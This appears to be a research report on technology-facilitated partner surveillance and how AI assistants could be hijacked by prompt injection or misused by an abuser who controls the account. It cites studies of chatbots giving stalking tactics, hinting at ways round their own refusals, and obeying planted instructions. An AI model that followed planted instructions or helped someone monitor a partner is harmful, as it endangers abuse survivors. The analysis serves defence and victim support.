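In the 2019 survey, 80 per cent of victims reported some stalking with technology, but this included unwanted calls, texts and emails. Among the victims who reported stalking with technology, 22 per cent said the offender had spied on them with tools such as cameras, listening devices or monitoring software, and 14 per cent said the offender had tracked them with a device or app. The survey took place before Apple began selling its AirTag tracker in 2021.

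Much monitoring needs no technology. Zhang Kudon and colleagues found that 18.6 per cent of women and 13.9 per cent of men had ever had a partner who monitored them by demanding answers about where they were and what they were doing. Location sharing lets such a partner check the answers.

Refuge's referrals rose from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Abuse involving smartwatches and rings rising at ‘alarming’ rate, charity warns*. The 967 referrals in the table cover an overlapping period, so the totals can't be added together. Refuge's *Leading the way* gives a figure of 168 for 2018, but the team only began supporting survivors directly that year, so some of the growth since then reflects a new service becoming better known.

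A caseload can rise because abuse is increasing, because more people recognise it, or because more professionals know where to refer them. Refuge believes its referrals understate the problem, since mainly complex cases reach the specialist team. It is probably right about the amount of abuse, but this doesn't show how much of the increase in cases is due to new abuse.

Big Issue's *Technology is creating new ways for domestic abusers to track victims* reports that about a third of women who contacted Britain's National Domestic Abuse Helpline said their abuser was using technology. The magazine applies that share to the 1.4 million women who experience domestic abuse in the UK each year and concludes that hundreds of thousands are affected. The estimate may be right, but women who contact a helpline may face more severe or varied abuse than those who don't.

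### Abusers who can simply sign in

Security research has traditionally focused on strangers who have to break in. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) cites a review of 40 smart-home security studies. Those studies considered 29 kinds of attacker and 100 kinds of threat, but almost entirely left out domestic abusers. A partner can often pick up the victim's phone, answer the security questions, or demand the password.

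*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed and colleagues, 2018) is a qualitative study of how abusive partners use technology. Its 89 participants were survivors of partner violence or professionals who work with them. Many of the attacks they described required little technical skill. The study introduced the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI is short for user interface) for an abuser who has valid access and uses the same screens and menus as any other user.

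Freed and colleagues also described abusers who owned the victim's phone or controlled its account. Someone who pays for a family phone plan is the phone company's customer, and so may be able to see call records without touching the other person's phone.

The study was qualitative, so it can't show what proportion of abusers work this way. It matters because it explains why familiar defences fail. A strong password doesn't keep out someone who knows it, and a warning about a new sign-in may appear on a device the abuser controls.

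Refuge's case records, which Big Issue published with changed names, show how abusers get into victims' accounts. Jayne's partner pressured her into sharing her login details to "prove she wasn't cheating", then used her banking and shopping apps to take out a loan in her name. After Leila left her partner and applied for council housing elsewhere, he broke into her email and intercepted the council's replies.

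In a third case, a woman whom Refuge calls Mina fled to emergency accommodation and left her smartwatch behind. Her abuser got into the cloud accounts linked to it, found her location and appeared at the refuge. The police recovered the watch and she disposed of it, but a private investigator he had hired found her at her next refuge, apparently using tracking technology.

Sharing access isn't abusive in itself. Levy and Schneier give the example of a man who wants to see when his wife is heading home so he can start dinner, but also wants to make sure she doesn't go near a certain person's house. The software can't distinguish between these motives. A couple may also agree to share their locations and never revisit the decision after the relationship deteriorates.

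Shared devices can reveal secrets even when nobody is trying to spy. Levy and Schneier describe how the governor of Alabama's messages to a lover appeared on his wife's iPad because the devices were synchronised. They argue that designers should treat this as a privacy failure, whatever one thinks of the affair.

### Spyware and dual-use apps

Abusers who want more access than a shared password gives them can install software. Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, built a system that searched the web and app stores for apps that could be used to spy on a partner, and used machine learning to help sort the results. Of the several hundred apps they identified, dozens were openly sold as spyware, but most were dual-use apps, which have a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone or protecting a child, and can also be used to monitor someone.

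Security software has difficulty classifying dual-use apps because an app that reports a phone's position to another person contains the same code whether that person is a worried parent or a violent ex-husband. Chatterjee and colleagues found that existing antivirus and anti-spyware tools consistently failed to flag these apps as threats. Flagging all of them would produce warnings about many families' ordinary safety apps.

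The researchers found that some developers encouraged misuse through advertisements, blog posts and customer support that promoted or assisted spying on a partner. In those cases, the developer's conduct provides evidence of intent that the code does not.

Almansoori and colleagues (2022) extended the search to 15 languages and 27 countries. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) reports that Almansoori's team found 3,988 dual-use apps among 51,868 on the Google Play Store, many in the parental control category. This 7.7 per cent share applies only to the apps examined, not to the whole store, because the researchers were looking for apps of this kind.

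*Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) gives a much lower figure of 854 for the same survey. The two papers may use different counts from it. Even by the lower count, hundreds of such apps were available from an official store, so using only approved apps does not rule out surveillance.

### Advice on infidelity forums

Survivors can describe what happened to them but may not know how the abuser learned to do it. For *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) therefore studied public forums where people discuss monitoring their partners. They collected more than 200,000 posts in 18,937 threads from five forums. Three were for people dealing with infidelity, and two were about phone spyware.

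The researchers read 250 randomly chosen threads from each infidelity forum. Surveillance of a partner was the subject of 78 per cent of the threads on one forum, 51 per cent on another and 18 per cent on the third, a large Reddit community. About a third of the threads on surveillance escalated, with other users encouraging or helping the person who wanted to spy. In some others, users talked the person out of it.

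Tseng and colleagues sorted the suggestions into three groups: using technical tools, with or without physical access to the partner's device; coercing or tricking the partner into unlocking a device or account; and hiring a private investigator. Some of the methods were new to the researchers. They passed their findings to a clinic that helps abuse survivors with technology.

The two spyware forums were mostly advertising. On one forum, the two most active users each took part in 95 per cent of the threads. One of them kept posting the same advertisement for a spyware product, and the other, whose username resembled the product's name, often added a short reply such as "Hello". Tseng and colleagues concluded that the company selling the product was trying to make the forum rank higher in web searches.

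Together, the forums had about 30 million views, not counting the Reddit community, for which no figures were available. View counts don't measure how many people went on to spy on someone, and the study excluded private groups and forums in other languages. But it does show that someone with a suspicion can quickly find both instructions and encouragement. Online advice for victims, by contrast, was often inaccurate or too vague to act on, according to a study by Almansoori and colleagues that Jadhav and colleagues cite.

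### Homes and cars

Abusers can use connected home devices to watch someone and interfere with their surroundings. Stephenson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who had experienced this kind of abuse or knew of it second-hand, and recorded 39 instances. Some abusers hid location trackers, and others used thermostats and light bulbs to harass people. The researchers also identified 21 barriers to stopping the abuse, including the difficulty of proving that a device was responsible. People who still lived with the abuser had very few safe options.

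In *Abuse Vectors*, another 2023 study, Stephenson and colleagues analysed web pages about such abuse and identified 32 devices. They sorted the abuse into four patterns: covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing a device, and using a device as its maker intended. These call for different remedies. Better passwords might prevent unauthorised access, but they would not stop abuse by the person who set up the family's camera and still has the main account.

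Refuge's specialists describe similar cases in NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline*, including hidden cameras, manipulated smart bulbs and covert use of voice assistants. Even by switching off a light remotely, an abuser can make someone doubt their own memory or remind them that he still has power over the house.

eSafety attributes part of the problem to design. Many devices lack a clear sign that a sensor is active, or an easily found list of everyone who has access. Researchers whom eSafety cites also found that the websites and apps for managing devices often failed to alert users to sign-in attempts, so a perpetrator could enter secretly and change the settings.

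A connected car may store its trips and report its position, and its app may let someone lock the doors, sound the horn or stop the engine remotely. After a separation, one partner may drive the car while the other's account still controls it. Family accounts, paired keys and secondary profiles can each preserve someone's access, and a survivor may remove one without knowing about another.

eSafety also describes products whose sellers openly promote abuse. In August 2025, sellers on TikTok Shop advertised GPS trackers for secretly following a romantic partner. The shop's own figures showed sales of more than 100,000 devices, though not how many buyers used them on a partner.

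### How stalkerware works

An abuser usually installs stalkerware and grants it broad permissions during a few minutes of physical access to the victim's phone. The abuser may instead give the victim a phone with the app already set up. The app then hides its icon or takes a harmless-sounding name, runs in the background and sends copies of the phone's data to the vendor's server. The abuser can read the data from anywhere by signing in to a website, often called a dashboard.

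Jadhav and colleagues analysed 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware that the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies and survivors' groups, had collected up to December 2022. They looked for nine capabilities, including location tracking, copying text messages, recording calls and logging what the victim types. Some apps also read social media chats through Android's accessibility services, which can read the screen and press buttons for the user because they are designed to help disabled people.

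The vendor's server and dashboard spare the abuser most of the technical work. The vendor therefore also holds the victim's messages, photos and a record of their movements, although the victim may never have heard of the company.

Victims of stalkerware are hard to count because the apps are hidden. Kaspersky, a security company, counted more than 31,000 affected users in 175 countries in 2023, according to Jadhav and colleagues. Kaspersky can only detect stalkerware on phones that run its products, so the true number is probably much higher.

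### What Android blocks

Google has banned stalkerware from its Play Store since October 2020, and successive versions of Android have narrowed what an app can do with a given permission. Jadhav and colleagues tested whether these changes had weakened stalkerware. They found that developers had responded, and saw little evidence that the apps had become less capable.

Android 11 introduced a permission that lets apps read phone numbers without broader access to the phone's status. Only 335 samples, 4 per cent of the collection, were written for Android 11 or later, and 136 of those still recorded the victim's calls. An app from outside the Play Store can declare an older version of Android as its target, and the phone then preserves some older behaviour for compatibility.

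A more basic weakness is that whoever is holding the phone can approve an app's permission requests. During installation that person is the abuser, who can also change settings that would otherwise restrict the app. Some samples in the collection contained no spying functions, only instructions to help a stalker install another app. If the warnings were more detailed, the abuser could still dismiss them, and the victim would not see them.

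Jadhav and colleagues did not study Android 14 or later versions, which have tighter controls on accessibility services for apps installed from outside an official store. They expected these controls to have a significant effect. Their results therefore describe Android as it was several years ago, and current phones may be better protected against stalkerware.

Maier and colleagues compared 20 sideloaded parental control apps with 20 from the Play Store. Eight of the sideloaded apps matched known signs of stalkerware. As a group, the sideloaded apps were also more likely to hide on the phone and had fewer safeguards against misuse. Sideloading is much rarer on iPhones, where Apple controls distribution more tightly. But neither Apple's nor Google's store rules stop an abuser who has the password to the victim's cloud account.

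### Leaks and prosecutions

Stalkerware can expose a victim's data to many people besides the abuser. Maier and colleagues found that three of the 20 sideloaded apps sent sensitive data without encryption and that half had no privacy policy. They also describe how hackers breached two stalkerware companies in 2018 and exposed private messages between spouses and between parents and children, including one child's messages about problems at school.

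In the same year, a breach at SpyFone, another vendor, exposed data about some 2,200 people. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused SpyFone of secretly collecting data on people's movements, phone use and online activity and of failing to secure it. The FTC's order banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also required SpyFone to delete the data it had collected illegally and to notify the owners of phones on which its app had been secretly installed.

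The order covered the victims' data as well as the company's future sales, which matters because closing a vendor doesn't delete the data on its servers. But it applied only to SpyFone and Zuckerman, and other vendors kept selling similar products.

Criminal cases are rarer. In 2014 US prosecutors charged the maker of the spyware app StealthGenie. Maier and colleagues report that the prosecution appears to have led some vendors to stop advertising to people with "cheating partners" and to present their apps as tools for monitoring children or employees, which did not require changing what the apps could do.

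More than a decade later, prosecutors brought a case against Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, which recorded the screens of phones and computers and let customers watch the recordings remotely. The company had closed after a hack in May 2024 exposed its data, including victims' screenshots. Fleming pleaded guilty in federal court in January 2026. The case shows that US prosecutors can prosecute a vendor who knowingly helps customers spy on other adults, but a similar case would be much harder to bring against the developer of a family-tracking app that some customers misuse.

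### The objection from support organisations

Kiera Brodie leads training on technology abuse at Refuge. In an interview with Summersgill in *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, she says that discussions of stalking concentrate on stalkerware, even though much stalking happens through compromised iCloud or email accounts. She worries that professionals will overlook these simpler methods, which can be just as damaging.

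A German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services supports Brodie's view. Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Die Hälfte aller gewalttätigen Partner greift auch mit Technik an*, reports that digital violence came up in 51 per cent of their consultations over the previous four weeks. The headline's claim that half of all violent partners also use technology to attack goes too far, because the survey covers only people who sought help.

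*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) counts how often the professionals mentioned each method. For every 100 consultations that involved technology, they mentioned signing in to accounts or using the victim's phone 91.2 times, Bluetooth trackers 6.3 times and stalkerware 2.8 times. One consultation could include several methods, so these figures are not percentages. The most common single method, at 24.3 mentions, was linking the victim's messaging app to the abuser's computer, one of the forms of standing access described earlier.

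The figures are professionals' estimates, and professionals interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part. Stalkerware is also designed to stay hidden, so the survey probably undercounts it. But the professionals would have to be missing about eight of every nine cases for stalkerware to be as common as linked messaging apps alone. Levy and Schneier likewise say that abusers use known passwords and similar access more often than spyware.

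An abuser who reads someone's email from another computer leaves no suspicious app on the victim's phone. If a support worker or police officer looks only for spyware and finds none, the victim may conclude that nobody is watching, or others may tell them they are imagining it. Brodie says Refuge created its specialist team partly because agencies were telling survivors that they were paranoid.

Stalkerware still deserves attention because one installation can collect location, messages, calls and keystrokes, and regulators can act against the company that sells it. Shared accounts usually involve no such company, so survivors have to rely on the service provider or the police. When Mina and Leila reported what had happened, the police said they could not act because the men had caused no harm.

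## Where a hijacked assistant resembles stalkerware and where it differs

Stalkerware, a shared password and a hijacked assistant can all give a watcher the same messages, location or audio. They differ in how the watcher gets in, how long the access lasts and what the victim can do about it. An abuser who set up the assistant can also use it to watch the victim without hijacking it. The table's entries are rough judgements.

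| | Stalkerware | Compromised or shared account | Assistant hijacked by injection | Assistant set up by the abuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access needed | Usually a few minutes with the phone | Often none, if the abuser knows the password | None | Once, or none if the abuser manages the account |
| Skill | Low, since the vendor does the technical work | Low | High to develop an attack, lower to copy one that still works | Low |
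| Cost | Usually a paid subscription | Nothing | Little money, but possibly weeks of work | Nothing, or an ordinary subscription |
| Reliability | High once installed, unless the phone blocks it | High | Low, and dependent on the model and its defences | High |
| Duration | Until someone removes it or the vendor closes | Until someone ends the access | One task, unless the attack creates standing access | Until someone changes the settings |
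| Traces left | A disguised app on the phone | Sign-in records and linked devices | The message with the planted text, and perhaps an odd entry in the assistant's history | Ordinary settings, which the victim may not be able to see |
| What removes it | Deleting the app or resetting the phone | A new password, signing out other devices, ending shares | The company's fix, plus deleting any memory, task or rule left behind | Taking control of the account or leaving it |
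| Who else is exposed | People who call, write to or live with the victim | The same people, plus anyone else using the account | Everyone whose words, image or location the assistant can reach | The whole household and its visitors |

### Where injection gives a partner an advantage

Injection requires neither the victim's phone nor a password. An email address can be enough, and almost any current or former partner has that.

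A partner also knows things that a stranger doesn't. They may know which assistant the victim uses, which apps are on the phone, and that the victim asks for a summary of the day over breakfast. They can also write a message about the children or the rent that wouldn't seem odd to the victim or be flagged by a filter.

These advantages matter most after a separation. While a couple live together, the abuser can often pick up the victim's phone. Once the victim has moved out, bought a new phone and changed every password, the abuser may have lost all the usual means of access but still know an address or a phone number. Blocking the abuser closes the most direct route, though parents who share custody may have to keep one channel open.

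Injection could therefore help an abuser who has no other access. It is much less useful to one who knows the passcode, because a passcode works immediately and every time. Support workers in the German survey mentioned abusers signing in to accounts or using the victim's phone more than 30 times as often as stalkerware. If abusers seldom use stalkerware, which they can buy ready-made, few are likely to spend weeks developing their own attack.

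### How reliable an injection has to be

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested how often models obey instructions planted in web pages, using 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise a page. When the models received the page as plain text, some of the smaller ones complied up to 8 per cent of the time. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish the main text from the rest, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

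Whether an 8 per cent success rate is low depends on what the abuser wants. Suppose they send one message every evening for 30 days. They would expect to succeed on two or three evenings, which is too few for continuous monitoring. But they would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough to learn a new address. At a 1 per cent success rate, that chance falls to 26 per cent.

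This calculation treats every message as an independent attempt, but in real attacks a given method tends to work nearly always or hardly ever. ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's research mode, worked every time in repeated tests, while the first method against Gemini failed every time after Google changed its defences. An abuser therefore needs a method that currently works on the victim's assistant, and most abusers could not develop one.

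People without technical skills might be able to buy a planted message that hijacks an assistant. Stalkerware vendors already sell them finished products, and advice of this kind spreads quickly on the infidelity forums described earlier. But a seller of planted messages would have trouble keeping the product working. Stalkerware runs on the victim's phone, whereas planted text aimed at an online assistant has to pass through the systems of the company that runs it on every attempt. If the company obtains one copy, it can adjust its filters and protect all its users at once, including those who don't know someone is targeting them, while stalkerware usually has to be removed one phone at a time.

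Central repair helps victims, but it can be slow. Google confirmed its fix for the problem in the second Gemini study 89 days after receiving the report, and the Grok leak still worked 11 weeks after xAI learned of it. Either delay is long enough for an abuser to find someone who has moved. A central fix also doesn't reach people who run an assistant such as OpenClaw on their own computers and haven't updated it.

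### What an inspection would find

A search for suspicious apps can miss a hijacked assistant, just as it misses a shared account. But the attack may leave better evidence of who was responsible than a stalkerware app, which shows that someone installed it but not necessarily who. The planted message could still be in the victim's mailbox with the sender's address on it. However, an attacker can use a false address, and a victim who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to keep the message.

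Before finding any technical sign, most victims would probably notice that the abuser knew too much. Clinics that help survivors with technology treat an abuser's unusually detailed knowledge of someone's phone activity as a possible sign of spyware, according to *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026). But any of the four routes in the table could give the abuser that knowledge.

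The remedy depends on whether stalkerware or a hijacked assistant is responsible. A factory reset usually removes stalkerware, but Prakash and colleagues warn that some spyware can survive on a phone whose built-in restrictions someone has removed, and that restoring apps from a backup may reinstall it. A reset does not affect a shared mailbox, an assistant's online memory or a family account that the abuser manages.

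An abuse survivor who asks a chatbot for help may get the wrong remedy. Prakash and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, with questions collected from research interviews, Reddit and Quora. They checked 268 answers against guidance from support organisations and other reliable sources, and judged 86 per cent inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

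Several of the errors came from misidentifying how the abuser had gained access. The chatbots recommended a VPN 21 times against spyware, account hijacking or harassment, none of which a VPN stops. Eleven times, they recommended changing passwords when the couple shared an account or device that the abuser might control. Nineteen times, they suggested securing the home Wi-Fi against spyware or an abuser who lived in the home.

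Removing any kind of surveillance can also alert the abuser. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate the chatbots' advice, and fear of retaliation came up 72 times in their comments. One participant, whose spouse paid the phone bill, expected an argument over why they wanted their own plan. An abuser who sent a planted message might not notice that it had been deleted, but would notice someone leaving a family account.

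### Injection outside the laboratory

Besides testing models, Khodayari and colleagues measured how common planted instructions are on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injection, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources brought the total to more than 15,000.

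Most of these instructions had little to do with crime. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and 1,500 to influence what an AI system would say about someone or something. The most common type was a request for a list of random numbers. In the main search, the sites' own operators had planted about 81 per cent of the instructions, and users had added fewer than 2 per cent through comments and posts. Khodayari and colleagues do not list spying on a person among the main aims.

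The study shows that people now use prompt injection in earnest outside laboratories. It is much weaker evidence about abusive partners, who would put instructions in an email, an invitation or a chat message rather than on a public page. Searching for known phrases also misses attacks worded to look innocent, such as the email that got past Microsoft's filters in EchoLeak.

Criminals have begun to send such emails too, including phishing messages found by the security firm Barracuda. But none of the research described so far, on injection or on partner abuse, includes a confirmed case of someone using injection to monitor a partner. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the surveys mostly asked about older methods, and a victim whose phone and accounts appeared normal would have little reason to suspect the assistant.

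For now, prompt injection makes partner surveillance easier only by removing the need for physical access, which could matter a great deal to someone in hiding. Many abusers can already sign in to their partner's accounts, and for them injection is a harder and less dependable way to get the same access.

### When the abuser gives the orders

Injection research usually assumes an outside attacker, so it leaves out the abuser who sets up the assistant and uses it as intended.

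eSafety defines coercive control as a pattern of abusive behaviour over time that creates fear and denies independence within a relationship. Suppose the abusive partner manages the family's account, which includes the calendar, speakers and doorbell. They ask the assistant for a summary every evening and learn who came to the house, which appointments their partner added and when nobody was home. A parent could make the same request to check that the children got back from school.

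The defences proposed after the Gemini attacks would not stop an abuser who is the account holder, even if they worked correctly. A classifier would search the calendar for planted instructions and find none. Running the request with and without the outside data would produce the same action, because the account holder had asked for it. An assistant that planned its steps before reading anything would include the surveillance in its plan. If the assistant asked for confirmation, the abuser would give it.

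The assistant can also search a year of messages for every mention of a friend, a solicitor or a flat, and interpret what it finds. In *Chapter One*, the survivor jessmaeve describes a partner who put transcripts of recorded calls and text messages into a chatbot for "analysis", which hardened the partner's suspicion. This is one person's account, but the partner needed only an ordinary chatbot and a willingness to record someone.

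An abuser can also make the victim instruct the assistant. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request in the voice of a woman who at first refused to let her boyfriend see her location but now blames herself. She asks for help with a letter that apologises to him and promises to do what he says. The researchers gave versions of this request to seven models in nine languages, varying the boyfriend's reasons and how upset he was.

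GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter, which shows that consistency is possible. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. They were also more likely to refuse when the boyfriend claimed to be protecting her, but not when he said an ex had cheated on him.

In some replies, models identified the problem and then made it worse. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash told the woman that the boyfriend's argument was a form of manipulation, but the letter it drafted for her said that she had decided to turn on location sharing.

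Chang and colleagues tested only writing, but some assistants can also operate apps. The woman in their test explained her situation, so a model could recognise signs of pressure. If she had simply asked an assistant to share her location with a named contact, the request would have contained no such signs, and she would probably have confirmed it if asked.

### Whether chatbots refuse to help stalkers

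When an abuser is an authorised user, the model's refusal to help is one of the few safeguards left. Mehrotra's *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (22 October 2026) reported that safeguard's failure to a wider audience and advised people facing spyware, tracking or shared accounts to get human help. Its findings apparently come from Prakash and colleagues, whose study covers the same chatbots.

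Of the 193 questions in that study, 54 appeared to come from people who wanted to monitor someone, including one looking for spyware for a particular phone model. All four chatbots gave some answers that could help a perpetrator. Ruth and Aimee, the two designed for survivors, answered two-thirds of such questions.

The two-thirds figure may mean only four answers out of six, because the researchers assessed a smaller sample for Claude, Ruth and Aimee, with just six questions of this kind. The GPT and Claude models dated from August 2024 and February 2025, and companies have replaced both several times since. The researchers also told these two models that the user was a victim of abuse, which gave them a reason to help. A stalker could make the same false claim, though, so the result still reveals a weakness.

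Other tests found large differences between products. When the technology site Futurism gave Grok prompts about stalking, Grok described specific tactics and recommended spyware apps. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts and encouraged the user to seek mental health care. EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* reports that more recent versions of those four also refused, at least at first, to provide a home address. But the question didn't name anyone whose address they could have looked up, so this was an easy test.

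*Invisible No More*, a report by Refuge with Durham and Swansea universities, found that chatbots can help abusers stalk and harass their victims and evade a police investigation, according to CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026).

A determined person would also do more than ask a chatbot a blunt question. Kim, Ristenpart and Dell tested Gemini and ChatGPT with four scenarios of how an abuser might use conversational AI. They presented the study, *AI-facilitated Coercive Control*, at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support*, a white paper that summarises the study, reports that both chatbots refused direct requests for harmful content, but that persistence or changes to the assistant's settings could get past the refusals. The researchers then obtained material for harassment, intimidation,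 surveillance and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgement).

Kim (2026) also reports in *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* that the chatbots sometimes gave hints on getting around their own restrictions. The harm could also escalate as the abuser refined the results over several rounds. The study shows what the products could do for an abuser, but it doesn't measure how many abusers use them this way.

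In one of the four scenarios, an abuser exercising coercive control uses injection to bias an AI system's answers instead of stealing data. The danger is easy to see if the system is the victim's own assistant. Someone who is unsure whether a partner's behaviour is normal may ask a chatbot before telling a friend or calling a helpline. If the abuser has influenced the reply, the victim may be told there is nothing to worry about, and would have no reason to suspect tampering.

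Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tried to build a defence against the authorised user. They wrote 110 requests to an assistant based on OpenClaw, half as people who wanted to manipulate, isolate or deceive someone, and half as people who feared that someone was doing this to them. A safeguard that refuses anything about secrecy or control would fail the second group, so they scored the assistant on both refusing the manipulators and helping the potential victims.

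A gate can check each answer before the user sees it and replace those that would help with manipulation. In one test, the gate raised refusals to manipulators by 33.6 percentage points and protective answers to victims by 39.1, compared with a general instruction to be safe. No harmful answers remained, according to the AI model that judged them. But that model's scores also determined which answers the gate blocked, which partly explains the perfect result. The test also used a small model and simulated tools.

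The gate works best when a request reveals its purpose, as "help me keep someone emotionally hooked on me" does and a request for a nightly summary of the family calendar does not. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a website about the research by Prakash and colleagues, suggests that AI systems should consider who controls a device or account and whether access is consensual. An assistant usually can't tell this from the request, and an abuser has good reason to lie if it asks. On a system such as OpenClaw, the person who runs the assistant could also remove the gate.

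## Which capabilities should be off until someone turns them on

When a capability is off, the assistant can't use it, however convincing the request. A planted message then fails even if the model follows it, and an abuser has to turn the capability on before using it. How often this protects anyone depends largely on the default settings, because many people never change them.

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse measured how a default affects a small privacy decision. They asked people online for permission to contact them about future health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to agree, but nearly everyone stayed on the list when they had to tick a box to refuse. The wording had changed along with the default, so they ran a second experiment to separate the two and found that each had its own effect.

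People may think harder about whether to turn on a camera than about whether to join a mailing list. But a flatmate who appears in the picture never sees the setting, so the default matters even more to bystanders than to the user, who can change it.

### OpenClaw's two layers of settings

OpenClaw's documentation gives the default settings for most of its capabilities. The app on each paired phone or computer has its own switches. The central program, called the gateway, also has a policy on which commands it will pass to those devices. The person who runs the gateway, called the operator, controls that policy. A command works only if the app's switches and the gateway's policy both allow it, the operator has approved it for that device, and the device's operating system has granted any permission it needs.

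OpenClaw classifies ten commands as dangerous or privacy-heavy, and the gateway blocks them until the operator allows them. These commands take photos, record clips, move a camera, record the screen, read a health summary, search texts, send texts, and add contacts, calendar entries or reminders. The table compares them with some commands not on the list.

| Capability | On the device | Gateway's policy |
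|---|---|---|
| Photos and video clips | On for iPhones and older Android installs; off for Macs, Linux and new Android installs | Blocked |
| Searching or sending texts (Android) | Needs the phone's SMS permission | Blocked |
| Recording a Mac's screen | Needs the screen-recording permission | Blocked |
| Screenshots and live view of a computer | Desktop sharing is on | Allowed once the operator approves the device's request |
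| Location | Off | Allowed |
| Reading notifications and the call log (Android) | Needs the phone's permission | Allowed |
| Reading contacts, calendar and latest photos | Needs the phone's permission | Allowed |
| Viewing and operating an Android screen | Off until the owner enables Accessibility Control | Allowed |
| Push-to-talk | Needs the microphone permission | Allowed |

Location sharing is off by default on the phone itself, while an iPhone's camera commands are off by default at the gateway. Suppose a woman's iPhone is paired with a gateway that her husband runs. He can allow the camera commands without touching her phone, and they will work whenever she has the app open and iOS has granted it camera access. To get her location, he would have to change a setting on her phone, so the switch on her device protects her more than the one on his gateway.

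The user may well have granted the camera permission already. OpenClaw's *iOS app* describes pairing an iPhone by scanning a QR code, for which the app requests the camera. iOS gives that permission to the app as a whole, so once someone allows it to scan the code, iOS no longer stops the app from taking photos. Pasting the code as text avoids the need for camera permission during pairing.

Older Android installs still have the camera on because OpenClaw's developers, when they made "off" the default, left it on for existing users so that the update would not break a working feature without warning. This helped people who used the camera, but it also left the camera on for people who had never thought about it. The developers could have asked each existing user once whether to keep it on. They were stricter with the Apple Watch. Anyone who paired a watch before voice calls became part of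 the setup has to connect it again to authorise voice.

OpenClaw's Linux version deliberately has no command for recording sound alone, but its video clips include sound by default, so a clip from a camera facing a wall is effectively a sound recording. Making clips silent by default would prevent some accidental recording, but a hijacker could still request the sound. Recording sound therefore needs a separate permission that the assistant can't grant itself.

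### Reading is harder to undo than writing

Half of the ten blocked commands change something, such as adding a contact, and the other half capture or read data. Several of these choices look odd as protection against surveillance. For example, the gateway blocks adding an appointment but allows reading the calendar, and it blocks adding a contact but allows searching all of them. This is sensible if the main worry is that the assistant will make unwanted changes, since the owner can delete a false appointment. But the owner can't undo the disclosure once a watcher has read a real one.

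The most serious gap is on Android. The gateway blocks searches of text messages but lets the assistant list notifications, which often contain the same messages. According to Google's *Control message storage & access*, an app with permission to read notifications can also read messages that were end-to-end encrypted. The list includes only notifications currently on the phone, not years of history, but a watcher who checks every hour would miss little. The gateway also allows a command that acts on notifications by default. Many chat notifications have a reply button, so if this command can press it, an assistant that isn't allowed to send texts could still answer one.

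Similarly, recording a computer's screen requires a special opt-in, but taking screenshots only requires the operator to have approved a device that offers them, and that approval carries over each time the device reconnects. An assistant that takes a screenshot every few seconds is effectively recording the screen without the opt-in.

A better test for surveillance risk would be how much a watcher could learn from one unauthorised use of a capability, and about how many people. By that test, the camera, microphone, screenshots, notifications, message search, call log and background location should be off by default. So should automatic call answering and anything that keeps running by itself, such as a forwarding rule. Timers, volume, screen brightness and new reminders can be on by default. Contacts and calendars are harder to classify, because they expose many bystanders but are also the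 reason many people want an assistant.

Capabilities that are off by default can still be easy to turn on. OpenClaw's iPhone app requests optional access when the owner first uses a feature, instead of showing a page of permissions at the start, so the owner only has to answer one question. However, planted text can also trigger a first use, and a busy owner might agree to the request. The request should therefore appear only when the owner's own words started the task.

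The Zoom attack used Zoom's own camera permission, so the restriction needed to be on the assistant's ability to open other apps and links. That ability could be off by default for every app except those the owner has chosen.

### Decisions that last indefinitely

Commercial assistants also keep some capabilities off until someone turns them on. But that choice usually stays in effect until someone reverses it, and it may allow more than the person intended.

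| Assistant | Capability | The decision that comes first | What then happens without another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Android | Location | Granting the phone's location permission | Gemini uses the device's general area |
| Siri on iPhone | Answering calls | Turning on automatic answering, by hand or by voice | The phone answers calls by itself after a delay |
| Alexa | Drop In | Permission from both people, if their accounts are separate | Calls connect without anyone accepting |
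| ChatGPT | Searching Gmail | Connecting the mailbox | Research tasks can search it |
| OpenClaw | Photos | Allowing the command on the gateway | The assistant can take photos with any device approved for that command |

Some of these decisions are better informed than others. Someone who turns on automatic answering knows that the phone will pick up calls, but someone who connects a mailbox for a single research task may not expect the connection to be there six months later. An OpenClaw operator who allows photos from a camera in the garage does so by command name rather than by device, so the entry also covers a phone in the bedroom if the operator has approved photos there. OpenClaw's separate list of blocked commands overrides everything else, but it also works by command name.

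### Narrower permissions

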